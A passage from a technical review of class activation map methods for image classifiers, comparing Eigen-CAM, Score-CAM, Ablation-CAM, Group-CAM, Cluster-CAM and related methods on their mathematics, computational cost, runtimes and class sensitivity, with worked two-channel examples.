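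Karmani and colleagues describe Eigen-CAM's maps as conservative, meaning that they locate the object but do not cover all of it. Centring may be part of the reason, because once the channel means have been subtracted, setting negative cells to zero removes every location that projects below the image's average and so shrinks the highlighted region. If the component had the wrong sign, this step would remove the object itself. Karmani and colleagues cite pytorch-grad-cam, and if they took Eigen-CAM from it, they probably tested the centred version rather than the formula that Muhammad and Yeasin published.

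Their own method, KPCA-CAM, replaces principal component analysis with kernel PCA, on the grounds that a linear combination of channels may oversimplify what a nonlinear network has learned. It builds a matrix K with one row and one column per location. Each entry is a kernel, a function that measures how similar the activations at two locations are. The heatmap is

L = K · V_1

where V_1 is here the first eigenvector of K. If the kernel is the ordinary product of the two lists of activations, K = O O^T. Its first eigenvector is then u_1, and the map is σ_1²·u_1, which looks the same as the uncentred Eigen-CAM map after rescaling. Any difference between the methods therefore comes from the kernel or from the implementation.

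The sigmoid kernel passes the product x_i · x_j through tanh:

K_ij = tanh(γ · x_i · x_j + r)

Karmani and colleagues set γ to 0.1. With the offset r at zero, the two-channel network gives a map of about [1, 0.96; 0, 0] after rescaling, compared with [1, 0.5; 0, 0] for Eigen-CAM. The sigmoid kernel brings weaker cells close to the peak value. If the upper-right activation were 0.8 instead of 4, Eigen-CAM would give that cell 10 percent of the peak, below the threshold for the box, while the sigmoid kernel would give it 47 percent. Boxes drawn from KPCA-CAM maps should therefore cover more of the object, which raises the test score.

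The RBF kernel, exp(−γ·‖x_i − x_j‖²), depends only on the distance between two lists of activations. Inactive locations all have a similarity of 1 to each other, so a large inactive background can score highly. In the two-channel network, with the published γ of 0.001, the inactive lower-left cell gets a higher value than the strongest cell. Karmani and colleagues attribute this kernel's weaker results to overfitting and noise, but its insensitivity to the strength of activations may matter just as much.

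They also ran ROAD, a test that comes closer to measuring faithfulness. They replaced the 25 percent of pixels that each map ranked highest with weighted averages of neighboring pixels, then measured the change in the network's confidence. A more negative score means a larger fall. On VGG-16, Eigen-CAM scored −54.84, the sigmoid version −55.05 and Grad-CAM −55.37. Eigen-CAM and the sigmoid version were almost equal on ResNet-50, at −44.18 and −44.21, and Eigen-CAM did slightly better on DenseNet-161, at −33.67 against −32.30.

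The sigmoid kernel more than doubled Eigen-CAM's localization accuracy on VGG-16 but hardly changed how much the highlighted pixels mattered to the network. This would be expected if the kernel mainly flattens the map. The box depends on the map's values, while ROAD depends only on the order of the pixels, which stays the same in the two-channel example.

### GFR-CAM and the later components

The decomposition produces many components, and each can show only one pattern. Muhammad and Yeasin also displayed maps from the second component, which in their sample images supported different categories from the first. *Decom-CAM* (2023) went further and split a class-specific version of the activations into several orthogonal maps. Safavigerdini, Yaghooti and colleagues (2025) designed *GFR-CAM* mainly to produce such additional maps. They criticize existing methods for "explanatory tunnel vision",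 because a single heatmap highlights one object and leaves out the rest.

Like uncentred Eigen-CAM, GFR-CAM first projects the activations onto their first eigenvector. It then subtracts the part of the activations that can be predicted from this first component, finds the first eigenvector of what is left, and repeats. In the two-channel network, the first map is [8, 4; 0, 0] and the second is [0, 0; 0, 4], which recovers the region that Eigen-CAM missed. Safavigerdini and colleagues show examples in which the later maps separate a lizard's head from its limbs, or pick out different objects in a scene.

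Safavigerdini and colleagues maintain that the later components of ordinary principal component analysis often degrade into noise and that theirs do not. Their procedure, from *Gram-Schmidt Methods for Unsupervised Feature Extraction and Selection* (2023), has the user choose a family of functions for predicting the data from the earlier components. They tried polynomials of degree two and three but settled on linear functions as the best trade-off between runtime and quality. For the linear version, the mathematics does not support a difference between their components and the ordinary ones.

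With linear functions, the prediction from the first component is the part of each location's activations that lies along v_1. Subtracting it from O turns O^T O into O^T O − σ_1²·v_1·v_1^T, whose first eigenvector is v_2, the second right singular vector of O. Each later round gives the next singular vector in the same way. Linear GFR-CAM therefore produces O·v_1, O·v_2 and O·v_3, which the singular value decomposition gives in one step.

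Their experiments nonetheless show large differences. They measured Average Drop (lower is better) for the later maps on a Swin Transformer, a network that uses attention instead of convolutions.

| Component | Eigen-CAM | KPCA-CAM | GFR-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 91.31 | 84.69 | 80.43 |
| Third | 94.23 | 89.76 | 87.21 |

If the experiments used the linear version, the gap between Eigen-CAM and GFR-CAM probably comes from centring, signs or rescaling, which matter more for the later maps. The second map must be orthogonal to the first, so the products of their corresponding cells sum to zero. If the first map is positive everywhere, the second must contain both positive and negative cells, and flipping its sign swaps the highlighted regions.

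Masking the image with even GFR-CAM's second map lowers the network's confidence by about 80 percent, so the region it highlights does little on its own to support the class. The map may still be correct, because confidence in the first object's class should fall if the map isolates a second object. Average Drop cannot distinguish this case from a map of noise.

The first maps of Eigen-CAM and GFR-CAM should be identical apart from centring and scaling, but they score differently in the GFR-CAM paper's tests. On ResNet-50, the ROAD score was −16.2 for Eigen-CAM and −58.7 for GFR-CAM, and the paper treats the lower score as better. However, its formula takes the confidence left after altering the least relevant pixels, subtracts the confidence left after altering the most relevant ones, and halves the result, so a good map should score high. Until that contradiction is resolved, the scores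 show that the two implementations produce different maps, but not which one is more faithful.

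## What the methods cost to run, and how the cost has been cut

Eigen-CAM runs the network once per image, while Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM run all or part of it once for every channel in the target layer. Pham notes that research on class activation maps did not consider running time until Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, because CAM and the gradient methods were fast enough. The amount of computation depends on the number of channels, the resolution of the image and the size of the network. It also depends heavily on whether the software recomputes results it could have stored.

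### Operations per image

A forward pass on a 224 by 224 pixel image takes about 15.5 billion multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) in VGG-16 and about 4.1 billion in ResNet-50. Almost all of these are in the convolutional layers. The classifier head takes only 0.12 billion in VGG-16, where it has three fully connected layers, and 0.002 billion in ResNet-50, where it has one. A method that reruns only the head therefore needs far less computation than one that reruns the whole network.

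Grad-CAM adds a backward pass through the head, which takes about as much computation as running the head forward. Software that propagates gradients back to the first layer uses roughly three times the computation of a forward pass in total, which is still a small amount.

Score-CAM applies its masks to the input image, so it needs a full forward pass for each channel, plus one to get the activation maps. That makes 513 passes for VGG-16, which has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer, and 2,049 for ResNet-50, which has 2,048. Scoring a baseline image adds another pass, but software can skip it because the softmax across channels cancels the baseline.

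Ablation-CAM changes only the feature maps. It can keep them from the first pass and rerun the head alone, once per channel.

Eigen-CAM needs one forward pass and a decomposition. For VGG-16, the map is, up to scale, the first eigenvector of a 196-by-196 matrix, which is the activation matrix multiplied by its own transpose. Finding this eigenvector takes on the order of 0.1 billion operations. For ResNet-50 the matrix is only 49 by 49. A routine that also computes all 2,048 channel vectors does much more work than the map requires.

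| Multiply-adds per image, in billions | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 15.6 | 4.1 |
| Eigen-CAM | 15.6 | 4.1 |
| Ablation-CAM, rerunning only the head | 79 | 8.3 |
| Ablation-CAM, rerunning the whole network | 7,900 | 8,400 |
| Score-CAM | 7,900 | 8,400 |

Score-CAM needs nearly the same amount of computation on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, because ResNet-50 has four times as many channels but uses about a quarter of the arithmetic per pass. Score-CAM does about 500 times as much work as Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and about 2,000 times as much on ResNet-50.

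These counts are for one target class. Every masked or ablated pass gives scores for all classes, so software that stores the scores can produce Score-CAM or Ablation-CAM maps for more classes with almost no extra computation. Grad-CAM needs a backward pass for each additional class.

### Ablation without rerunning the network

If only global average pooling and one linear layer follow the target layer, Ablation-CAM doesn't need the extra runs at all. Let b be the constant (bias) term of the linear layer. The logit of the target class is

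y = b + Σ_j w_j · m_j

Setting A_k to zero makes its mean m_k zero and leaves every other mean as it was, so the logit becomes the same sum without the k-th term:

y_k = b + Σ_{j≠k} w_j · m_j

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

y − y_k = w_k · m_k

Removing a channel lowers the class score by the classifier weight times the channel's mean activation, and both are known after the first pass. For the linear head of the two-channel network, this gives drops of 3 and 5, the same as removing the channels one by one. On ResNet-50 it takes 2,048 multiplications instead of 2,048 runs of the head. The constant b cancels when the two scores are subtracted, but it is still part of y, the score that Ablation-CAM divides by.

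The same reasoning gives the drop in probability. Removing channel k lowers the logit of each class c by w_k^c · m_k, where w_k^c is the classifier weight for that class. With 1,000 classes, this takes 1,000 multiplications per channel, or about 2 million for all of ResNet-50's channels, plus a softmax for each channel. Removing several channels at once lowers the logit by the sum of their separate drops, so on these networks the channels have no redundancy for the logit.

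The closed form fails if the head has a hidden layer. For the capped head, y = min(m_1 + m_2, 3), it gives channel 1 a drop of 3, but the true drop is 2.

VGG-16 still allows a partial shortcut. Its first fully connected layer is linear up to its ReLU, and removing a channel changes only 49 of the layer's 25,088 max-pooled inputs. Software can subtract their contribution from the layer's stored pre-ReLU output and then run the rest of the network. This reduces the work per channel from about 0.12 billion to 0.021 billion multiply-adds, and the total per image, including the first pass, from 79 billion to about 26 billion.

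Score-CAM has no such closed form, even on ResNet-50, because it masks the input image, which must then pass through dozens of convolutions and ReLUs before reaching the pooling layer.

### What caching saves in practice

The Ablation-CAM code in pytorch-grad-cam does some unnecessary computation. It runs the network once, stores the target layer's output, and replaces that layer with one that returns the stored activations with one channel set to zero. By default, it runs the modified network on 32 copies of the image at a time, zeroing a different channel for each. The layers before the target layer still process every copy, although the replacement layer doesn't use their output.

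Each repeated run therefore skips the operations in the target layer, so the saving is largest when the target is a large block. If the target is the entire convolutional part of VGG-16, each repeated run needs only the head's operations, and the total is close to the 79 billion in the table. If the target is only the last convolution, each run skips 0.46 of its 15.5 billion operations, or 3 percent.

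On ResNet-50, users commonly choose the last residual block, which accounts for about 5 percent of the computation in a pass. Ablation-CAM then needs about 7,900 billion multiply-adds, compared with 8.3 billion if the software reran only the head. If a user finds Ablation-CAM about as slow as Score-CAM on ResNet-50, the software's extra computation may well be the reason, rather than the method itself.

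Splitting the network at the target layer and feeding the stored activations directly into the second part would fix the problem. The split is simple at the end of a block, but inside a residual block the software would also have to store the values that bypass the target layer.

No form of caching helps much when the target layer is early, because most of the network comes after it. In ResNet-50, the first stage of residual blocks ends after about a fifth of the arithmetic. Removing each of its 256 output channels in turn would mean rerunning the remaining four fifths every time, about 850 billion multiply-adds in all. That is a tenth of what Score-CAM needs at the last layer, but only because the early layer has fewer channels.

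The code also has an experimental setting that removes only a chosen fraction of the channels. It assigns the original score to the channels it skips, so their weight is zero.

### Measured run times

Three groups have timed the methods on graphics cards, and the table gives their results in seconds per image. *Group-CAM* (Zhang, Rao and Yang, 2021) averaged its times over 5,000 ImageNet images. *Cluster-CAM* (Feng, Ji and colleagues, 2023) and *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) also timed their own methods.

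| | Zhang and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Dekdegue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics card | RTX 2080 Ti | RTX 3070 | GTX 1080 Ti |
| Network | ResNet-50 | probably AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 0.078 | 0.028 |
| Ablation-CAM | not timed | 2.206 | not timed |
| Score-CAM | 2.46 | 4.647 | 4.036 |
| Group-CAM | 0.09 | not timed | 0.498 |
| Cluster-CAM | not timed | 0.382 | not timed |
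| Score-CAM relative to Grad-CAM | 82 times | 60 times | 144 times |

A few seconds may not matter to someone examining one photograph, but at the speeds Zhang and colleagues reported, processing the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take 25 minutes with Grad-CAM and 34 hours with Score-CAM.

The ratios on ResNet-50 are 82 and 144, far below the 2,000 expected from the operation counts. The most likely reason is that a graphics card is more efficient when it processes many images together. Score-CAM can process its 2,048 masked images in batches, whereas Grad-CAM on a single image leaves most of the card idle and spends much of its time on fixed overhead. The gap would widen again if Grad-CAM also processed several photographs at once. None of the three groups gives a batch size with its timings, so this explanation is partly guesswork.

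Feng and colleagues reported timings consistent with running the masked images one at a time. They list 256 passes for both Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which matches the number of channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, one of the two networks they used. The other, VGG-16, has 512 channels there. If the network was AlexNet, Score-CAM needed about 45 times less arithmetic than in Zhang and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, yet it took nearly twice as long. Each masked pass took about 18 milliseconds, compared with 1.2 milliseconds on ResNet-50.

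Ablation-CAM took about half as long as Score-CAM in the same test. On AlexNet, rerunning only the head would cut the arithmetic by a factor of about 12, so either the software also reran the earlier layers or overhead again took up most of the time.

Dekdegue and colleagues' timings also differ between datasets, even with the same architecture. Score-CAM took 4.0 seconds per image on ImageNet and 1.9 seconds on PlantVillage, a collection of leaf photographs. This could be because the implementation skips channels with no activation and the leaf photographs activate fewer channels. But Grad-CAM, which has no masked passes to skip, also ran faster on PlantVillage, taking 0.016 seconds instead of 0.028, so a difference in machine load seems at least as likely.

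One method combines a Grad-CAM map with a Score-CAM map and takes 4.219 seconds on ImageNet. Any method that needs a complete Score-CAM map takes at least as long as Score-CAM itself, so most attempts to save time reduce the number of masked images.

### Grouping the channels

Group-CAM makes one mask from many channels. Zhang and colleagues first compute the Grad-CAM weight w_k of every channel. They then split the channels, in the order in which the layer stores them, into G groups and combine each group into a small Grad-CAM map of its own:

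M_g = ReLU( Σ_{k in group g} w_k · A_k )

Group-CAM sets the lowest 70 percent of the values in each group's map to zero, rescales the rest to the range 0 to 1 and enlarges the result to the size of the image to make the mask M'_g. To avoid sharp edges, it fills in the hidden parts from a strongly blurred copy of the photograph instead of fading them to gray. Each group's weight is the score of this mixed image minus the score of the blurred copy. The heatmap is the sum of the masks multiplied by their weights, after a ReLU.

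With the default of 32 groups, ResNet-50 needs 32 masked passes instead of 2,048. Zhang and colleagues also measured how the number of groups affects quality, using the insertion score minus the deletion score on 5,000 images. The result was 50.51 with one group, 53.07 with four, 54.17 with 32 and 54.56 with 256. Thirty-two groups therefore gave about 90 percent of the improvement over one group that 256 groups gave, with an eighth of the masked passes.

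Unlike Score-CAM, Group-CAM depends on gradients. With the capped head, every gradient is zero, so all the groups' maps are blank and cannot be used as masks. Zhang and colleagues point out that Group-CAM with a single group and no filtering is Grad-CAM. Neighboring channels also do not necessarily respond to the same thing, so a mask may combine a dog's ear with a patch of grass. Because the final sum uses the rescaled masks, a group with very weak evidence enters it at full contrast, whereas Score-CAM sums the original activations, which limits the contribution of weak evidence.

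Timings differ more between tests for Group-CAM than for any other method. Zhang and colleagues found it 27 times faster than Score-CAM, but Dekdegue and colleagues found it only 8 times faster. With the time for Grad-CAM subtracted, Group-CAM took about 2 milliseconds per masked pass in the first test and 15 in the second, where Score-CAM took only about 2. Dekdegue and colleagues may have run Group-CAM's masks one by one, or their blurring and filtering may have been slow.

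Feng and colleagues criticize Group-CAM for splitting the channels without regard to their content. Cluster-CAM instead groups channels whose feature maps look alike. The usual version uses K-means, which assigns each feature map to the nearest of Q cluster averages, recomputes the averages and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Cluster-CAM then masks the image with each cluster's average feature map and scores the results, which takes Q masked passes. Feng and colleagues used six clusters in their timing test.

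Cluster-CAM also changes how the maps are combined. It keeps only the cluster with the highest score, which Feng and colleagues call the cognition-base, and the one with the lowest, the cognition-scissors. The heatmap is

L = β · F_base − (1 − β) · F_scissors

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. In a photograph of two dogs, an elkhound and a spaniel, the same two clusters exchanged roles when Feng and colleagues changed the target class from one breed to the other. Subtracting the spaniel's region then helps to isolate the elkhound.

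The subtraction treats the lowest-scoring cluster as evidence against the class, but that cluster may only support the class less than the others do. In the linear head of the two-channel network, with each channel as its own cluster and masks rescaled as in Score-CAM, the two regions score 2.5 and 5. With β at 0.5, the map is [−4, −2; 0, 2], which marks the top row as negative evidence although it supplies 3 of the 8 points. With more than two clusters, the map leaves out all but the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

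Feng and colleagues also found that, on AlexNet, too few or too many clusters produced confused maps for most pictures, though two clusters worked best for a photograph of beer. The best number isn't known in advance, and trying several values uses up part of the time saved. Cluster-CAM needed 43 times fewer masked passes than Score-CAM but ran only 12 times faster. Its six passes at 18 milliseconds take about 0.11 seconds, so most of Cluster-CAM's 0.382 seconds per image probably went into clustering and other overhead.

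*Ablation-CAM++* (Salama, Adly and Torki, 2022) sets whole groups of feature maps to zero instead of removing each one separately. Eshghi and colleagues describe the grouping as recursive. In an idealized case where only one of VGG-16's 512 channels matters, we could remove each half of the channels in turn, keep the half whose removal lowers the score, and repeat the process on that half. This would find the channel in nine rounds of two runs each, or 18 runs instead of 512.

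Real networks spread the evidence over many channels, so more groups need splitting. Removing channels together exposes substitutes that Ablation-CAM misses, such as two equally strong channels in the capped head. But it can also hide channels whose effects cancel. If one channel in a group raises the score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both may change nothing, and a procedure that discards groups whose removal has no effect would overlook two important channels.

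### Choosing the channels by gradient

Another way to save passes is to test only the channels that seem most promising. *gScoreCAM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The target is a phrase such as "a backpack" instead of one of a fixed set of classes. Score-CAM is even slower on CLIP's RN50x16 and RN50x64 versions than on ResNet-50, because their last convolutional stages have 3,072 and 4,096 channels. The closed form for ablation is not available for these networks, because they replace average pooling with an attention layer.

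The method computes the gradient of the matching score with respect to the feature maps, keeps the 300 channels with the highest gradients, and runs Score-CAM on only those channels. On RN50x16, this reduces the number of masked passes from 3,072 to 300. Chen and colleagues report that the method runs 8 to 10 times faster than Score-CAM and locates objects about as well.

This brings gradients back, but in a smaller role than in Grad-CAM. The gradient decides which channels enter the map, and the masked images decide how much each one counts. A noisy gradient that overrates a channel does little harm, since the masked image can still give that channel a low score. A gradient that underrates a channel does more harm, because a channel left out at this stage is never scored. In the head y = min(m_1, 2) + m_2, with m_1 above 2 and m_2 = 1, channel 1 has a gradient of zero. If we kept only one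 channel, the method would choose channel 2 and miss the region that supplies two of the three points. Keeping 300 channels makes this less serious, since other channels probably cover the same region. But saturation can still affect the method, unlike Score-CAM.

### Perturbing locations instead of channels

In Recipro-CAM, the number of scoring passes does not depend on the number of channels. As Pham explains it, the method takes the stored feature maps, keeps the activations of all channels at one grid location, and sets every other location to zero. The head scores the result, and this score becomes the heatmap's value at that location. The method repeats this for each of the H × W locations in the grid, where H and W are its height and width. It uses no channel weights, so the common formula does not apply.

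ResNet-50 has a 7 by 7 grid, so the method needs 49 runs of a very small head, which add about 0.1 billion multiply-adds to the forward pass. VGG-16 has a 14 by 14 grid, so the method needs 196 runs and about 24 billion multiply-adds. Eshghi and colleagues note that the method's developers report that it runs much faster than Score-CAM.

On ResNet-50's last layer, even these 49 runs are unnecessary if the score is the logit. Keeping only location (i, j) reduces the mean of channel k to A_k(i,j)/Z, so the score is

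L(i,j) = b + (1/Z) · Σ_k w_k · A_k(i,j)

This is the CAM map apart from the constant b and the factor 1/Z, which both disappear when software rescales the heatmap to the range 0 to 1. With the linear head of the two-channel network, the method gives [2, 1; 0, 5], the same map as Grad-CAM. It can differ from Grad-CAM only when the head has hidden layers or the target layer lies earlier. With the capped head it gives [2, 1; 0, 1], a sensible map, whereas Grad-CAM's was blank.

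The method misses evidence that depends on several locations at once. For example, the head y = min(m_1, m_2) needs both regions to be active, so every location scores zero on its own and the map is blank. A fully connected head was also probably not trained on feature maps with a single active location, just as a whole network is not trained on mostly gray photographs. Pham rates the method highly for efficiency but lists irreproducible results as its limitation.

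The number of runs grows with the number of locations in the grid, not the number of channels. An image of 448 by 448 pixels has four times as many locations as one of 224 by 224, and at an early layer there can be more locations than channels. For a 224 by 224 image, the first stage of ResNet-50 has 256 channels but 3,136 locations, so Ablation-CAM would need about a twelfth as many runs.

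## Whether the maps depend on the class being explained

Eigen-CAM doesn't use the classifier head, so it runs the network only once and is class-agnostic, meaning it gives the same map whichever class the user asks about. Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM compute their weights from the target class's score, so their maps can differ between classes, but tests have given conflicting results on how much they differ.

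### One map for every class

The Eigen-CAM formula, L = O · v_1, contains only the activations O and their first right singular vector v_1. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Eigen-CAM therefore gives the same heatmap for the class "cat" as for "dog". Replacing every weight in the classifier head with a random number would not change the heatmap either.

In the two-channel network the map is [8, 4; 0, 0] for every head. With the head y = m_2, the whole score comes from the lower right, but the map marks only the top row.

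A method can use gradients and still produce maps that are not class-specific. *CAManim* (Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues, 2023) also describes the gradient method FullGrad as non-discriminative, and reports that Guided Backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for different classes, although that method starts from the gradient of a single class's score.

Eigen-CAM has a class-specific variant, EigenGradCAM, which *MetaCAM* (2023) lists among the variants of Grad-CAM. Like Seg-Eigen-CAM, it multiplies the activations by the gradients before the decomposition. With the linear head, this turns the two feature maps into [2, 1; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 0, 5]. Their squared values sum to 5 and 25, so the first component now marks the lower right, though the map still shows only one pattern.

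### Misclassified and adversarial images

Muhammad and Yeasin consider it a strength that Eigen-CAM does not use the class score. They show two ImageNet photographs that VGG-16 misclassified. For the first, the network gave "dogsled" a probability of 0.543, "collie" 0.133 and "Groenendael", another dog breed, 0.088. Eigen-CAM highlighted the collie. They report that the other methods they tried failed to locate it. For the second, the top three classes were "stole" (0.153), "kimono" (0.063) and "Windsor tie" (0.055), and Eigen-CAM highlighted the tie.

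These examples support their view that the convolutional layers can detect the right features in an image that the head then misclassifies, but they don't explain the wrong answer. Someone who wants to know why the network chose "dogsled" needs to see the evidence for "dogsled", and a map that leaves out the collie may be correct for that class. It would be fairer to compare Eigen-CAM's map with Grad-CAM's map for "collie", which can be computed whatever the network predicts. The viewer also supplies the link between Eigen-CAM's map and the word "collie", since Eigen-CAM would have produced the same map if the head had ranked the classes in the opposite order.

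The second demonstration uses DeepFool, a method that alters an image imperceptibly until the classifier's prediction changes. Muhammad and Yeasin applied it to two photographs classified by VGG-16. Grad-CAM's maps changed along with the prediction, while Eigen-CAM's stayed almost identical and still located the object. They infer that adversarial noise affects the fully connected layers more than the convolutional ones.

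That inference does not follow from an unchanged map. The head is a fixed function that receives only the activations, so a different prediction requires different activations. Suppose the two-channel network has two classes, and that a dog lies along the top of the image and a cat at the lower right:

cat = m_1 + 5·m_2 = 8

dog = 3·m_1 + m_2 = 10

The network predicts "dog". Suppose a perturbation raises the one active cell of channel 2 from 4 to 7. The mean m_2 rises to 1.75, the logits become 11.75 for the cat and 10.75 for the dog, and the prediction changes to "cat". Channel 1's squared activation is still larger, at 80 against 49, so the Eigen-CAM map stays [8, 4; 0, 0]. The prediction changed because the activations changed in a direction that the first component leaves out. A real perturbation would spread much smaller changes over many channels, but the first component could leave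 them out in the same way. Muhammad and Yeasin may be right that the fully connected layers amplify small changes, but testing this would require measuring the changes layer by layer.

A map that still highlights the main object despite classification errors and adversarial noise is a robust way to find that object. But if the map stays the same when the network's answer changes, it cannot explain why the network gave that answer, so it is unsuitable for many of the uses people have for class activation maps.

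### What a class-agnostic map is still good for

Eigen-CAM can still show what the target layer responds to most strongly. If the first component highlights a watermark or a hospital's label in every image, that is worth investigating, although the head may give those activations little weight.

An object detector returns many boxes, each with its own class and score, so it has no single score to explain. The step that filters the boxes also often interrupts the gradients. Eigen-CAM avoids both problems, but its map describes the whole image and cannot show why the detector drew a particular box.

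*On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* studies networks that are trained to place images of the same class close together and have no class score. It uses Eigen-CAM because the method works whatever form the output takes. The study leaves Eigen-CAM out of its contrastivity test, which measures how much a map changes with the class, because Eigen-CAM gives only one map per image. It also cites Muhammad and Yeasin for the claim that Eigen-CAM's maps closely match features connected to the predicted class. Muhammad and Yeasin's two misclassified photographs suggest otherwise, since each map matched a class that the network had ranked second or third.

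Eigen-CAM cannot compare the evidence for two classes, trace an error to the region that caused it, or show what in a scan led the model to predict "malignant" instead of "benign". In Wang and colleagues' comparison of "bicycle" and "person", Eigen-CAM would produce the same map for both classes.

### Score-CAM's cat and dog

Score-CAM uses the same masks and feature maps for every class, so only the channel weights can separate one class from another. Wang and colleagues compared weights from logits and from post-softmax values on a photograph of a dog and a cat. The map for the dog, the predicted class, was good with either. The map for the cat also covered the dog, but only when the weights came from logits.

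The two-class network shows the same pattern. The mask of channel 1 leaves m_1 at 2.5 and m_2 at 0, so the logits are 2.5 for the cat and 7.5 for the dog. The mask of channel 2 leaves m_1 at 0 and m_2 at 1, so the logits are 5 for the cat and 1 for the dog. The cat's probability is 0.007 with the first mask and 0.98 with the second. A blank image gives both classes a logit of 0 and so a probability of 0.5, which Score-CAM subtracts as the baseline.

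| Score | Softmax across channels | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | no | [20, 10; 0, 20] | [60, 30; 0, 4] |
| Probability | no | [0, 0; 0, 1.93] | [3.95, 1.97; 0, 0] |
| Probability | yes | [2.19, 1.10; 0, 2.90] | [5.81, 2.90; 0, 1.10] |
| Logit | yes | [0.61, 0.30; 0, 3.70] | [7.99, 3.99; 0, 0.01] |

With plain logits, the dog map is clear, but the cat map highlights the dog as strongly as the cat. With plain probabilities, each map highlights only one animal. The third method applies a softmax across channels, which keeps the weights nearly uniform. As a result, 53 percent of the cat map's heat falls on the dog, even though the probabilities from the two masks are almost as different as they could be.

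The cleanest cat map may not be the most faithful. In this network the dog's region contributes 3 of the 8 points in the cat's logit, so a map that explains that logit should show some heat there. The map made from probabilities leaves it out because the same region adds 9 points to the dog's logit and, as with Grad-CAM, probabilities show what favors one class over another.

In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, VGG-16 gave "bull mastiff" 49.6 percent and "tiger cat" 0.2 percent, and Score-CAM located both animals. It can locate an unlikely class because its weights depend on the scores of the masked images, which can be high even when the full image's score is low. In the two-class network, the cat's probability rises from 12 percent in the full image to 98 percent once the mask hides the dog. Li and colleagues argue that score-based weights carry little information about a class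 with a low score, but this should apply mainly when no channel's mask isolates the unlikely class.

In their pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007, Ablation-CAM hit 58.19 percent of the time, 20 points below Score-CAM and 23 below Grad-CAM. This is surprising, since Desai and Ramaswamy had reported that Ablation-CAM's maps were class-discriminative. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker results of score-based methods to how little the scores of improbable classes change, but rescaling the heatmap should undo any shrinkage common to all the weights. Ablation-CAM's problem with negative scores may also have contributed, because the test covers every class present in each image and some of those classes may have had negative logits.

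### Testing for different maps on one image

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested whether the maps depend on the class. For each network and dataset, they drew 1,000 random validation images and kept those that the network classified correctly. For each image, they made one map for the class with the highest score and one for the runner-up, selected the top 5 percent of pixels in each map, and measured the share of these pixels that the two maps had in common.

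They treated a method as class-sensitive if the median overlap was significantly below 50 percent, using a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which does not assume that the overlaps are normally distributed. They acknowledge that this standard is lenient, since two random selections of 5 percent would overlap by only about 5 percent. The test included Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM but not Eigen-CAM, whose overlap would be 100 percent on every image. The table shows the p-values for networks trained on ImageNet. A value near 1 means that the overlaps tended to be above 50 percent.

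| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | ConvNeXt | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | below 0.0001 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | below 0.0001 |
| Score-CAM | below 0.0001 | 1 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| CASE | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

Score-CAM passed on three networks, while Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM passed only on DenseNet, and that pass depended on the target layer. When Williamson and colleagues moved the target from DenseNet's last convolution to the normalization layer just before the pooling, Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM failed with p-values of 1, and Score-CAM still passed. They attribute the two methods' success at the last convolution to sparse, selective features, because fewer than 20 channels were active per class on average. But the last convolution in DenseNet-201 outputs only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach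 the classifier, so 20 active channels are not particularly few. The result at the normalization layer seems a better guide to whether the maps depend on the class, because that layer contains everything the classifier receives.

High overlap is not always a fault. The runner-up for a correctly classified terrier is often another terrier breed, and the same head and fur may support both. Williamson and colleagues say that maps for related classes should differ less than maps for unrelated ones, but their test does not separate the two kinds of pair. On ResNet-50 the grid has only 49 cells, so the top 5 percent of pixels covers about two and a half cells. The test therefore mostly measures whether the peak moves, and a map could change a good deal elsewhere and still fail the test.

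Low overlap is not always a merit, since random maps would easily pass this test too. Williamson and colleagues describe Score-CAM's explanations on ResNet as often visually identical or absent. A blank map has no top 5 percent, so the software must pick pixels arbitrarily, and these will rarely match the other map's top pixels. Blank maps may therefore account for part of Score-CAM's success.

To check that the highlighted pixels also mattered to the prediction, Williamson and colleagues removed the top 5 percent of pixels in each map and measured how much the model's confidence fell. On ResNet-50 the average fall was 0.134 for Ablation-CAM, 0.135 for Score-CAM, 0.136 for Grad-CAM and 0.141 for CASE, and no method differed significantly from CASE. Methods that differ sharply in class sensitivity can therefore find influential pixels similarly well.

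CASE, a gradient method, takes the gradient of the target class and subtracts the part that points in the same direction as the average gradient of the three classes most often confused with it. In the two-class network, the classifier weights are (1, 5) for the cat and (3, 1) for the dog. Subtracting the shared part leaves (−1.4, 4.2) for the cat, so only the lower right remains after the ReLU.

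### Explaining the difference between two classes

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, attribute the problem to the quantity the map explains. Similar classes have similar classifier weights, so Grad-CAM, which reduces to CAM when the last layer is linear, gives them similar maps. They use a photograph of a blue grosbeak, a blue bird that differs from the grandala mainly in wing color. The Grad-CAM maps for the two species were nearly identical and lay mostly on the body.

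Finer-CAM explains the difference between two logits instead. For Score-CAM, the raw score of channel k becomes

S_k = f_c(X · H_k) − γ · f_d(X · H_k) − f_c(X_b)

where f_c and f_d are the logits of the target class c and a similar class d, H_k is the channel's mask, X_b is the baseline image, and γ sets the strength of the comparison. Zhang, Gu and colleagues use γ = 0.6 and average the weights over the three most similar classes. The extra logits come from the same forward passes, so the comparison costs almost nothing. In the two-class network, the cat's raw scores change from 2.5 and 5 to 2.5 − 0.6·7.5 = −2 and 5 − 0.6·1 = 4.4. Used directly as weights, they give the map [0, 0; 0, 17.6], which leaves out the dog without any use of probabilities.

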